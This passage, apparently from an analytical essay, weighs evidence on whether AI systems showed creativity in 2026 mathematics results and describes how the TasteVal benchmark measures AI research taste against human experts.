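The argument uses no advanced theory, so the problem may have been hard mainly because the people who posed it expected the opposite answer. Astra solved it in all six attempts, using what appear to be three different arguments, for as little as $47.

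### How often AI succeeds

Scientific American, citing a page that Tao had started, reported that AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved in the months after October 2025. Most of that help was literature search. In many other cases, a model combined known theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model produced an original proof with little human input.

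Three large trials give the number of attempts as well as the successes:

| Trial | Attempted | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 conjectures marked open | 4 with new solutions and 9 by finding old ones |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 statements in Lean | 9 |
| Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 hard conjectures | 2 by the best model, within budget |

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) reports that the May trial cost a few hundred dollars per problem. The nine statements belong to seven problems, four of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider clearly resolved. Of the other three, the AI had settled two of the three parts of one, a variant of another, and the last under two of the three possible readings of an ambiguous term.

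The low success rates in the table are not directly comparable, because the problems differ so much. Bloom has said that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for the unit distance problem and numbers 146 and 183, which were famous in their fields and the subject of many papers.

Bloom estimated that, before the trial, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems as hard and interesting as the 68. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs that month.

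## How creative the results were

Mathematicians who disagree about whether an AI result was creative often apply different tests. Some look for a new concept or an unexpected link between two fields. Others ask whether the result surprised specialists, whether the main idea came from the AI or from a person working with it, or whether the idea has helped with other problems. Sceptics also ask whether the AI had an insight or just made an enormous number of attempts.

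Specialists can look for new concepts by reading the proof, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But a finished proof rarely shows where its main idea came from or how many attempts failed first. Only a record of the work could show that, and companies seldom publish one. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) complained that people announce AI's successes but not its failures, and often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing power used.

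Surprise is an imperfect guide to creativity, because even a routine calculation can surprise specialists if none of them had thought it worth doing. Human help is also hard to measure. Even telling an AI that a conjecture is false may count as mathematical help, since Gowers thought this was the first hint an expert would need to solve the unit distance problem.

Insight and the number of attempts also overlap, because people usually try many approaches before one works and use what they learn from each failure to choose the next. A search is closer to brute force if earlier failures don't affect what it tries next. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster, who wrote after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, "This is a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions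 a second. A machine can beat people this way without having any ideas they would call creative. In May, Clark had instead compared AI's results with AlphaGo's Move 37, which experts admired for its originality.

### The three results Clark named

The table uses OpenAI's September proof for Navier–Stokes and the unit distance problem for the Erdős problems.

| Test | Navier–Stokes | Jacobian conjecture | Unit distance problem |
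|---|---|---|---|
| New concept or link | New mechanism made from known parts | New map, whose geometry others explained later | New link between number fields and points in a plane |
| Surprise to specialists | At the construction, not the answer | At the formula more than the answer | At both |
| Main idea from the AI | Yes, by OpenAI's account | Unclear | Yes |
| Use for other problems | No clear case yet | Counterexamples to related conjectures | Sum-product conjecture and others |
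| Insight rather than volume | Mixed, with about 10,000 agents | No record of the search | Mostly insight |

The unit distance result does well on every test. Its ingredients were old, but the one specialist who reported having thought of the central idea had set it aside. Quanta Magazine called the result influential because, within a few days, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites it as proof that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics on its own.

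The creativity of the Navier–Stokes result is harder to judge. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, said it was agreed that "everything built on" the approach of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. That may be true of the general direction, but not of OpenAI's central mechanism.

The search also used a very large amount of computing. Bubeck put the cost at several million dollars, while Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, put it at $15 million or more. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten of the solutions it announced in August would cost about $2,000. Even at Bubeck's figure, Navier–Stokes cost roughly ten thousand times as much as the average August result. Much of that money went on agents whose work never entered the proof, though OpenAI's staff did pass useful findings between groups of agents, so the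 groups were not searching blindly.

Two of the five tests remain unanswered for the Jacobian conjecture because the record is missing. Clark's claim that AI systems supplied core insights therefore has strong support for the unit distance problem, fairly good support for Navier–Stokes and little for the Jacobian conjecture. All three results are creative in the narrower sense that they needed an idea specialists lacked or had not expected to work.

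### OpenAI's release of 6 October

Six days before Clark's newsletter appeared, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Clark did not name the release in his forecast, though it may have included some of the Erdős problems he mentioned in Bangkok. The release is the best evidence from that autumn of how much mathematics AI was producing, because OpenAI said how many problems it had tried.

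Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) published an analysis, *On mass-produced math*, on the website Paradigm 3. The model had attempted about 4,000 major open problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. Complete Lean certificates accompanied 42 percent. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues considered a normal level of error in frontier mathematics.

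The full solutions cover about 234 problems, or 6 percent of those attempted. OpenAI had earlier announced a 45 percent success rate.

Despite its low success rate, the model does not seem to have just got lucky on a few easy problems among thousands. Some of the 372 it solved were probably easier than they looked, but 90 were on a list of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems, and Leech and colleagues judged at least three to be worthy of a Fields Medal. Specialists had worked on some of these for decades, and if there was an easier route, they had missed it.

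The model also didn't spend long on each problem. The published results took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly valued at $100 to $1,000. If the failures took as long as the successes, OpenAI used about 32 hours for each of the 372 problems. That is too little computing for the 10,000-agent search behind the Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI got so many results in October by trying many problems with modest effort on each.

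Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 percent, were counterexamples. By contrast, two of the results Clark named were counterexamples, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also worked by constructing a single example. Gowers's reaction to the unit distance result suggests that a proof may need a bigger new idea than a counterexample. Most of the October results were general proofs, though these can also come from known methods.

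One of the most important results in the release concerned the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that these real parts all equal 1/2. Before October, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from thin regions at the edges of this range that narrow as the imaginary part grows in size. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8.

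Whether this result counts as creative depends on the test, because the method looked familiar but its success astonished people who knew the field. It came with a new sieve, a method for counting numbers such as primes by removing others, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. One commenter quoted by Leech and colleagues put its originality at "nothing much". The number theorist Frank Calegari, however, called it a strong intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without proving the Riemann hypothesis as well.

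Other results departed more clearly from earlier work. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) highlighted a faster way to multiply matrices that used a completely different approach from the one behind previous records. Another paper showed that any operation on a quantum computer can be carried out efficiently with the help of a suitable classical lookup function. Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed this question in 2007, and most of Aaronson's colleagues had expected the answer to be no.

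OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, along with compressed summaries of the model's attempts. Outsiders could study the other proofs but could not see how the model arrived at them.

### Known tools and new ideas

Many mathematicians doubt that AI does more than recombine what people have already written. Similarly, Melanie Matchett Wood thinks experts would have found the counterexample in the unit distance problem if they had spent time looking. Tao makes the more general point in his essay that AI's success in mathematics depends on theories that people have built and rebuilt over centuries, which are the source of its training data.

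Mathematicians also build on what others have written, so this dependence alone does not distinguish AI from them. The objection is stronger if AI only combines ideas in ways that a competent specialist would have tried. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, another of the October results, is a good test because specialists have now studied it closely.

Subhash Khot's conjecture concerns a large set of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns on a clock with p hours. It says that even when some choice of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1 percent is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody has a fast method. If it is true, many well-known methods for finding approximate solutions to other problems are already as good as any fast method can be.

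A standard way to prove such a statement is to encode possible answers as long, highly redundant strings, so that a test can detect a false answer by reading only a few symbols. Earlier attempts used the Long Code and the Hadamard code and ran into the limitations of both.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. After a first look at OpenAI's paper, she told him that it "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", which she called "some alien craziness". She found the paper almost unreadable without help from AI.

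Moshkovitz then spent weeks studying the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other experts, and also used GPT-6 Astra. In a November lecture on it, she described the innovation as "Hadamard with a noise test". Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, wrote that she explained how the new code, which has a tree structure, gets around the limitations that had stopped earlier attempts.

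The code was therefore a version of the Hadamard code, and less strange than it first seemed. But specialists had known the Hadamard code for decades without finding this version. It is a "recombination" only in the loose sense that much human mathematics is. Moshkovitz also thought there might be a proof based on another, more natural code, which mathematicians may eventually prefer to the AI's idea.

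Her experience is also a reason to be careful with early reactions. On 7 October, Aaronson wrote that almost none of the new proofs had apparently been understood by anyone yet. Anyone who judged their creativity that week was relying on abstracts, quick readings or the fame of the problems. Clark published his forecast on 12 October.

### Who has the ideas

Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the future of mathematics could be heavenly for people with "vision/creative ideas that AI could help check and implement". Her description leaves the creative role to people, even though the main innovation in the proof she was writing about came from an AI.

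Others proposed the same division of work. Willison (2026) quotes a June IEEE Spectrum article on what Tao calls "big mathematics", a large-scale collaboration in which people would do the creative parts and AI most of the technical work. In October, in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) shared a report from Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences. The report also listed "providing key ideas" among the tasks for which human expertise would remain essential.

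By October this was hard to reconcile with the unit distance proof or the Unique Games code. The academy had a stronger case on another task on its list, identifying promising questions, because in all the famous cases people had asked the question, often many decades earlier.

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, took the opposite view in a guest post on Tao's blog, *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026). He wrote that the AI systems he had worked with were "already producing beautiful new ideas", going far beyond impressive calculations or quick versions of arguments that a strong researcher would already understand. He concluded that the world would need many more mathematicians, because people would have to understand these ideas before relying on them, for instance when deciding whether to build a power plant with a radically new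 design.

Sahai gave no examples of the ideas, so readers have to take his judgement on trust. But he was a researcher who had used the systems himself, so he was better placed to judge than someone who had only seen the announcements.

Tao's position differs from both. In his August essay, he asks what mathematicians want from solving problems and sets aside what AI can do. He argues that the goals of mathematics used to support one another. Someone working on a hard problem might develop a new technique, other researchers would take it up, and students would learn it. A solved problem was therefore a good sign of other valuable results. Tao invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. AI companies have strong financial reasons to aim at solved problems, and their systems may solve them without producing the other benefits.

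Clark relied on the old connection between solving hard problems and having new ideas when he said in Bangkok that work at the frontier implicitly tests creativity. If an AI can solve a hard problem without a new idea, a list of solved problems is no longer enough to show that it was creative. Tao (2026), in *Math 2.0*, later criticised the "excessive emphasis on automated solving of open problems by AI", though he did not say that the solutions lacked ideas.

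Tao also thinks AI's writing makes new ideas hard to find. In his experience, AI-generated papers dwell on trivial steps and pass quickly over the most interesting ones, or even obscure them. Human authors usually leave signs of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show readers where to slow down. Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposed a remedy in another guest post, *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* (Sanderson, 2026). He suggested that mathematicians give a compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit they have traditionally given a new proof.

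Tao cites the First Proof project as an exception to reporting bias. Mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but whose solutions have never appeared online. The organisers fixed the list of problems beforehand, so nobody could report only the successes. In the second batch, experts graded answers from four AI systems that used models public in late May. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced an essentially correct and well-written solution, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. As with TheoPhysEval, though, each problem came from someone who had already solved it.

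Aaronson cares less about what to call the achievement. In September he wrote that he expected never again to prove a theorem because someone needed him to. He accused sceptics of demanding a new feat each time AI accomplished the last one. He proposed asking whether someone in 2006 who heard the news of 2026 would have thought a singularity was beginning, and he was sure they would have. That is a strong reply to people who doubt AI's power, but it doesn't show that AI was creative, because a machine could also have impressed people in 2006 by brute force. His comments on particular proofs are more useful here because they distinguish old tricks from new constructions.

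### Results after the forecast

Most of the following results became public after 12 October, so they cannot explain why Clark made his forecast, but they show whether he had mistaken a brief run of successes for a lasting trend.

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The October result had limited the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis lowers that limit to roughly x^(1/2). For x equal to 10^16, ignoring smaller factors, the limit falls from 10^14 to 10^8.

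Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". If so, a person supplied at least some of the early direction, so the result supports Clark's claim about core insights less directly than the unit distance proof does. Alpöge also announced the Jacobian counterexample and worked with Claude on the unforced Navier–Stokes result and two elliptic-curve records, so much of the best evidence about Claude's mathematics comes from one exceptionally skilled user.

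The original Lean proof had 17.4 million lines. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000 within a week. The length of a first machine-written proof is evidently a poor guide to how much mathematics the result needed.

**VP ≠ VNP.** Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. In larger tables, the minus signs allow shortcuts that make the determinant easy to calculate. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. The number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

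Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, found the techniques in the two papers similar. Both begin with what he called a highly nontrivial kind of compression and end with diagonalization, "the oldest trick in the book". Diagonalization constructs an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place, and Georg Cantor used it in the nineteenth century. Aaronson thought it should let the proofs avoid a barrier that blocks many other approaches.

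Specialists had developed an elaborate research programme, geometric complexity theory, to target a closely related question. The AI proofs take a more direct route that does not use it. They are creative in the sense that the field's main effort had gone into a different approach. Two companies' systems produced similar arguments on the same day, which suggests that the route could be found from the existing literature, although mathematicians had not taken it.

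**Minimum spanning trees.** Another result from that day came with the clearest statement about who had the idea. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier methods had come extremely close to this speed or had reached it by making random choices. Computer scientists had sought a method this fast without randomness for decades.

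Aaronson quotes the three authors as saying that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI", with minimal intellectual intervention from people. They used GPT-6.2 Astra, then checked and simplified its argument. They would normally have received credit for these ideas, so they had little reason to exaggerate the AI's contribution.

**The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.** Aaronson had a more personal interest in the proof that Physical Superintelligence announced on 6 November, because it concerned a conjecture he had made with Andris Ambainis. The conjecture is about polynomials that take bits (0s and 1s) as input and give outputs between 0 and 1. It says that if the degree is low and the output varies noticeably, at least one bit must substantially influence the output. An ordinary computer can then imitate a quantum algorithm on most inputs by reading the most influential bit, then the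 next, until little uncertainty remains. The new proof gives a minimum influence of roughly 1/d⁶ for a polynomial of degree d.

*Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) divides its argument into four main steps and connects each to earlier work on similar functions and on combinatorics. Aaronson thought people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. On that view, AI produced the result sooner, but the result was not beyond human mathematicians.

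PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits the company's research system with finding the proof, while Blanc and colleagues credit David Turturean, who used the system. Aaronson did not know how much PSI's software had contributed compared with the Anthropic model inside it.

**Elliptic-curve records.** An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, one of which is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve there meets the curve again at x = 129/100, y = 383/1000, which is another solution in fractions. Repeating such steps gives infinitely many. The rank of a curve is the number of independent starting solutions of this kind, and this curve has rank 1. Mathematicians do not know whether ranks can be arbitrarily large, so they search for curves of higher rank than any known.

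In 2024, Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29, the first improvement in 18 years. Epoch AI included the search for a curve of rank 30 in a collection of open problems because such curves seemed hard to construct. Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank* expresses the hope that an AI would solve the problem "because of a useful new idea". In August 2026, Claude, working with Alpöge and Ava Howell, found curves of rank at least 30 and then 31. Bischoff reported in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude needed only days to beat the record.

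Claude did not hold the record for long. *Rank ≥ 32* (Dujella, 2026) credits the next curve to Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li, and on 17 October, the day of Clark's lecture, theHigherGeometer announced that they "have the record again". Quanta Magazine covered the contest in November under the headline "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits". Epoch AI had hoped that the open problem Claude solved would require a new idea, but the AI-assisted searches had very quickly applied a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006.

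## TasteVal: how it measures research skill and what it found

TasteVal was the only test of AI research that Clark cited when he moved his forecast to 2027. P-Zero Research built it to separate research taste from implementation (writing code and running experiments), which many benchmarks already test. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) call the skill being measured "experimental taste" because the test supplies the problem.

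TasteVal estimates that Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts with less than half the compute. But in the work checked for novelty, neither the models nor the experts used a component new to the field.

### One run, step by step

P-Zero keeps its eight tasks secret so that no model can learn the answers in training, but it published one task it had decided not to use. In this task, the system under test selects 500 million tokens of text to train a small language model, drawing on about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The score is the small model's average error in predicting good-quality text. All nine languages count equally, although the pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. The system therefore has to decide how often to repeat the Zulu, which pages to throw out and how to order the rest.

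The system under test acts as the Researcher and writes no code. It reads the task and the data, searches the web and describes an experiment in words. The sample run begins with a request for an equal share of each language, about 55.5 million tokens, as a baseline for later experiments. Reaching that share for Zulu means going through all the available text more than four times.

An AI monitor reads the description first. It rejects requests that dictate code, leave research decisions to someone else or would reveal the hidden test data. Another AI, the Coder, then writes the program, trains the model and reports the results. The Coder is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, so a Researcher gains nothing by being a better programmer. The Coder is not told whether it is working for a person or a model, and it is instructed not to explain results or suggest what to try next. A second monitor checks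 its reports for such advice. While an experiment runs, the Researcher can watch the measurements come in, ask another AI called the Liaison about the Coder's progress, or cancel the experiment.

The Coder scores each submission on a validation set and a test set. The Researcher sees the validation score and uses it to plan the next experiment. The test score stays hidden and determines the final result. If the Researcher has only fitted the quirks of the validation set, the test score will be worse.

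The run ends after 40 H100 hours (hours of work by one Nvidia H100 chip) or after 120 hours have passed. Idle time on the chip does not count towards the 40, so the Researcher can think for as long as it likes within the 120 hours. It can run only one experiment at a time, and its main difficulty is deciding which experiments to run.

### The experts

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience in the subject of their task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the University of Oxford. P-Zero paid each of them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field, then gave them the same Coder and budgets as the models. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

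This baseline is hard to beat in one way, because a model's score is its average over six runs on each task, while the human score is the best result from about three people. But three people is a small sample, and a company with an important problem would look for its best specialist.

The experts also had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their experiments per run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the description left too much out. Rejected experiments used no chip time, and the experts' rejection rate was 69 percent lower in their last ten chip hours than in their first ten. Working this way may have tried the experts' patience, but it probably didn't lower their scores much.

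### The compute multiplier and the performance multiplier

TasteVal's main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the compute the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 H100 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2x.

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the weaker run's final score. If a model finishes its 40 hours with the score the expert reached after 10, its multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25x. They combine the results with a geometric mean, first over the runs on each task and then over the tasks, so a 2x on one task and a 0.5x on another average to 1x.

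A multiplier of 2x means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip. It does not mean that half as many chips would be enough. More time lets a researcher learn from each result before designing the next experiment, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round.

The performance multiplier ignores time and compares final results. For a single run, the formula is:

s = (y − y_naive) / (y_expert − y_naive)

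Here y is the run's test score, y_expert is the expert baseline's score and y_naive is the score of a deliberately weak solution. Suppose the score is an error rate, where lower is better, and the weak solution gets 4.0, the expert 3.5 and the model 3.4. Then s = (3.4 − 4.0) / (3.5 − 4.0) = 1.2, so the model's improvement over the weak solution is 20 percent larger than the expert's.

The model's overall figure, m, combines its results on T tasks:

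m = (v₁ × v₂ × … × v_T)^(1/T)

Each v is the average of s over the runs on one task, counting any run worse than the weak solution as zero. If no run on a task beats the weak solution, v is set to 0.01, because a zero would make the whole product zero.

Jaffe and Sherburn use three references: GPT-4, the experts and Claude Opus 5.0. They compare each model with the reference closest to it in release date, treating the experts as if they had been released at the same time as Opus 4.8. They use more than one reference because comparing every model directly with the experts would not work for models far from the experts' level. All models that finished below the expert's first submission would get the same compute multiplier, however bad they were. A model that passed the expert's best score would get credit for how soon it did so, but not for how far it went beyond that score.

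They then convert the result into a multiple of the experts' efficiency. If Opus 5.0 were 1.5 times as efficient as the experts on some task, and a newer model were 1.4 times as efficient as Opus 5.0, the newer model would get 1.5 × 1.4 = 2.1x. They estimate the ratio between two references from models with multipliers between 0.05x and 3x against both. The headline figure for Opus 5.5 is converted through Opus 5.0 in this way, so it is an indirect comparison with the experts. The ratio between neighbouring references also varies by up to nine times from task to task. But when P-Zero compared every model directly with the experts as a check, the recent rate of growth hardly changed.

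### The results

P-Zero tested 20 models from 2023 to 2026. The table gives some of the results, with 95 percent intervals that Jaffe and Sherburn obtained by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
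| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Opus 5.5 is the only one of these models whose compute interval lies entirely above 1. Fable 5.1 and Astra probably beat the experts too, but that is less certain. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multipliers often vary by orders of magnitude between tasks.

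The difference in cost was much larger. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the chip and all the AI helpers. An average expert run cost $9,123 on the same basis, with the expert's time at $119 an hour, or about 30 times as much.

From GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about 85-fold. A single trend line fits this rise poorly, but two lines with a break at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 fit it well. Before the break, the multiplier doubled every 14.0 months (interval 6.6–54), which is growth of about 1.8 times a year. Afterwards it doubled every 3.0 months (1.7–5.0), or 16 times a year, with an interval from about 5 times to more than 130. Even the low end is much faster than the earlier trend, but the faster trend rests on less than a year of releases.

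Jaffe and Sherburn also report that older models such as o1 often found one workable solution and spent the rest of the budget adjusting its settings, while newer models kept finding improvements for longer. In 43 percent of Fable 5.1's runs, the chosen submission still improved after 30 hours, compared with 21 percent of GPT-5's.

More thinking also seems to help. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58x at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29x at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then stopped it from idling between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. Its multiplier rose to 2.11x, but the direct comparison with ordinary Opus 5.0 gives an improvement of 1.38 times, with an interval of 0.86 to 2.18, so the gain could be chance. The model also began to show habits that supervisors try to teach students. It wrote down numerical predictions before seeing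 the results, stated in advance what would make it abandon an experiment, and read more widely.

### Why only one measure accelerates

The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period (interval 8.4–29.8), with no significant change in December 2025. Clark quoted the three-month doubling time but not this slower one, which comes from the same runs.

They can both be right because most research problems get harder as the score improves. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.8 after 10 hours and needs another 30 to reach 1.0. A model that ends its run at 0.8 has a compute multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25x. A later model that reaches 1.0 after 20 hours and ends at 1.1 has a multiplier of 2x. The later model's final score is 38 percent higher, but its compute multiplier is eight times as high.

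The real results look similar. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose by 63 percent, from 0.70 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose more than eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30.

This may also explain part of the apparent acceleration. As models approach expert level, they reach the flatter part of the experts' curve, where each small gain in score corresponds to many hours of chip time. Steady progress in scores could then produce accelerating progress in compute multipliers. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated both measures as if the runs had stopped earlier, when the curves were presumably steeper. As this explanation would predict, the two growth rates moved closer together, with the compute multiplier doubling more slowly and the performance multiplier more quickly. With 5 hours instead of 40, the performance multiplier doubled every 10.5 months. The explanation is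 unlikely to account for all of the acceleration, since recent compute growth stayed within the original interval for every budget of 10 hours or more.

The compute multiplier is the natural choice for forecasting, which usually treats computing power as an input to research. But it is easy to misread, because a 2.3x multiplier means that better taste helps as much as 2.3 times as many hours on the chip would, and that may be only a little. On P-Zero's scale, Opus 5.5's final results were 14 percent better than the experts'.

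A separate experiment also found gradual progress. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the validation scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs, because a researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use chip time to get it. They compared the models with a crude method, which guesses that the next score will equal the last one, and with the best accuracy possible given random variation in training and scoring. The best models were about halfway between the two. If the trend continues, models will have covered 90 percent of the distance by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

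### How new the ideas were

In his newsletter, Clark presented TasteVal as evidence that AI systems were developing more of the "creative intuitions" that researchers associate with good scientific taste. He did not mention that P-Zero had searched the models' work for new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted submissions into four classes:

- **Tuned** submissions follow an existing recipe, such as one from a paper or a software library, and adjust its settings.
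- **Composed** submissions combine published components in a way that has not appeared as a whole, but use each component more or less as published.
- **Modified** submissions change the structure of at least one borrowed component.
- **Invented** submissions contain at least one structural component that does not exist in the literature.

They took 30 submissions from each of 18 models, 540 in total, spread evenly across each model's weaker, middling and stronger runs. The Researcher had chosen each submission as its official answer. Claude Fable 5.0 labelled them after searching the web for earlier work, with up to 100 steps for each one. It labelled none of them Invented.

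Because a new idea might have appeared in an experiment that the Researcher later dropped, Jaffe and Sherburn had about 1,600 more experiments from the best tenth of runs labelled, including failed experiments and ones the monitor had rejected. None of those was labelled Invented either.

The better models did more than adjust settings. Submissions from runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5x were mostly Tuned, while those from runs above 0.5x were mostly Composed. Each model before GPT-5.6 Sol produced at most one Modified submission out of 30.

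The experts' own submissions were 20 percent Tuned, 72 percent Composed and 8 percent Modified. There were only about two dozen, so 8 percent is about two submissions. The experts invented no new methods either, and the strongest models worked much as they did, by combining known methods well. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time to develop a new method, or the tasks may not reward one. Either way, TasteVal cannot show whether people have a creative advantage over AI.

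Fable 5.0 could have mislabelled some submissions. If it had missed obscure precedents, it would have labelled too many submissions Invented, so that error cannot explain a total of zero. It could also have missed a new idea by mistaking a loose resemblance for a precedent, but to reach zero it would have had to do this with every new idea in more than 2,000 cases.

The standard for Invented is also high. By P-Zero's definitions, even OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture might count only as Composed or Modified, because its ingredients were already in the literature. The absence of Invented submissions therefore doesn't rule out the kind of creativity that mathematicians saw in that proof. But the labels don't record whether any combination would have surprised a specialist, and Jaffe and Sherburn attribute most of the progress to "shallow and moderate optimization", meaning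 better tuning and moderately difficult adaptation of known methods.

Clark's phrase "creative intuitions" is reasonable if it means a feel for which known methods will work together, but too generous if it means having ideas that other researchers lack. TasteVal's findings fit better with his argument in May that an AI could do most AI research without radical new ideas.

Three days before Clark's newsletter, Epoch AI published early results from a test that did require a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which AI agents try to discover a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The paper's technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Any method that brought a similar improvement would count. The best agent achieved 15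 percent of that technique's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

This test is harder than TasteVal in one way that has little to do with creativity, because the human technique came from a paper that had already succeeded. Most human projects produce nothing as good, so a typical researcher might also have scored well below 100 percent. The test also covers only one technique. Even so, Owen and Bye tested the ability that Clark thought was missing in May, and found frontier models weak at it in the same week that he moved his forecast forward.

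### Where real research is harder

TasteVal gives the Researcher a quick, reliable score, which real research seldom provides. Someone training a large model may not know how to measure what matters, and may have to build a test first. Jaffe and Sherburn studied this with "messy" versions of four tasks, which withheld the validation data and the scoring method. They told the Researcher only that its work would be scored on hidden data.

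When the score was withheld on these tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see the score and might have lost as much efficiency without it. Both models sensibly built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that resembled its guess about the hidden data. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on a held-out part of its training data, and the results often predicted the real score poorly.

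If the two models really lose a similar share, the withheld score implies a lower level of AI taste but the same growth rate. AI would then match experts under realistic conditions one doubling later, or about three months at the recent rate. But two models and four tasks are too few to rely on this estimate.

Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because of randomness. In the strongest human runs, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and then ignored any single improvement smaller than it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment, whereas the experts usually changed one thing at a time. The experts also cancelled more experiments halfway through. Opus 5.5 proposed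 about 24 experiments per run, and the experts proposed about 49.

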